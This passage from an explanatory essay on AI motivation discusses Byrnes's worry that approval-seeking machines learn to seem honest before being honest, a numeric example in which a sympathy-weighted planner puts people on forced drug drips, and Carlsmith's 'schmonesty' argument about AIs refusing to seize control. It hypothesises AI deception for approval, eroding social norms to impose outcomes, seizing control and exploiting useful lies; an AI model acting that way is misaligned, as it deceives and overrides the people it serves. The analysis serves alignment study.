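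Byrnes doubts that admiring the right people would be enough. A machine motivated by one person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it became honest, because seeming honest is what earns approval. He would rather start with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, which he believes can grow into pride in telling the truth. His favourite plan is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that studies the dangers of superintelligence and tells people what it finds. He expects this plan to fail, but the others seem worse to him.

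His third worry is that goals about outcomes will override virtues. A machine that aimed for bliss for everyone but also respected social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted the bliss. The optimist replies that a machine with foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. The optimist also argues that because very strong sympathy leads to forced bliss and very weak sympathy does nothing, some strength in between must be useful without overriding other values.

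The example of the 1,000 people shows a gap in that last argument. Suppose the agent that minimises pain minus pleasure multiplies its gains by a sympathy weight. Before weighting, the medicine gains 180,000 units compared with doing nothing, and the drug drips gain 4,797,100. Suppose also that the agent subtracts 9,000 units for the effort of making the medicine, and 1,000,000 for the disapproval it imagines if it puts people on drips.

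| People affected | Disapproval of the drips | Sympathy weights at which it makes the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.005 to 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.005 to 0.22 |

Each case has a useful range of weights, as the optimist says, but the ranges in the first two rows don't overlap. A weight of 0.1, which works well for 1,000 people, leads to drips for 10,000 unless disapproval grows with the number of victims. Human sympathy may be safer partly because it doesn't add up across a population, since we respond mostly to the people we are thinking about. A planner that sums everyone's pain has no such limit, so designers would have to make disapproval count for more as the planner's power grows.

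### How human do safe motives have to be?

Human kindness looks hard to copy exactly, but an AI may not need an exact copy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that exactness matters most for an AI we would trust to shape the whole future according to its own values. An AI that only has to follow instructions and turn down chances to seize control can judge its actions correctly even if its motives are somewhat strange.

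Carlsmith imagines two AIs that behave honestly throughout training. One cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty in all the training examples. The second AI isn't necessarily dangerous, because schmonesty only has to give the right answer in situations where the AI could do serious harm. People's ideas of honesty also differ in borderline cases, and we still trust one another in unfamiliar situations.

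Carlsmith compares recognising a cat with drawing the most cat-like picture possible. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still sort photographs well, but the picture it would draw as the most cat-like might look nothing like a cat. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to go rogue is more like sorting photographs. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action imaginable.

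This is a good reply to the view that safe motives must match ours perfectly, and if it is right, even a rough form of Approval Reward could work. But Carlsmith does not think it solves the problem. An AI that also pursues long-term goals may find a harmful plan that its scruples permit, or its goals may outweigh those scruples. Strange motives also make behaviour harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on them in machines smarter than we are.

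LeCun's planner would also be a harder test of such scruples than a photograph is of a cat detector, because its search would favour any useful lie that schmonesty allows, even though honesty forbids it.
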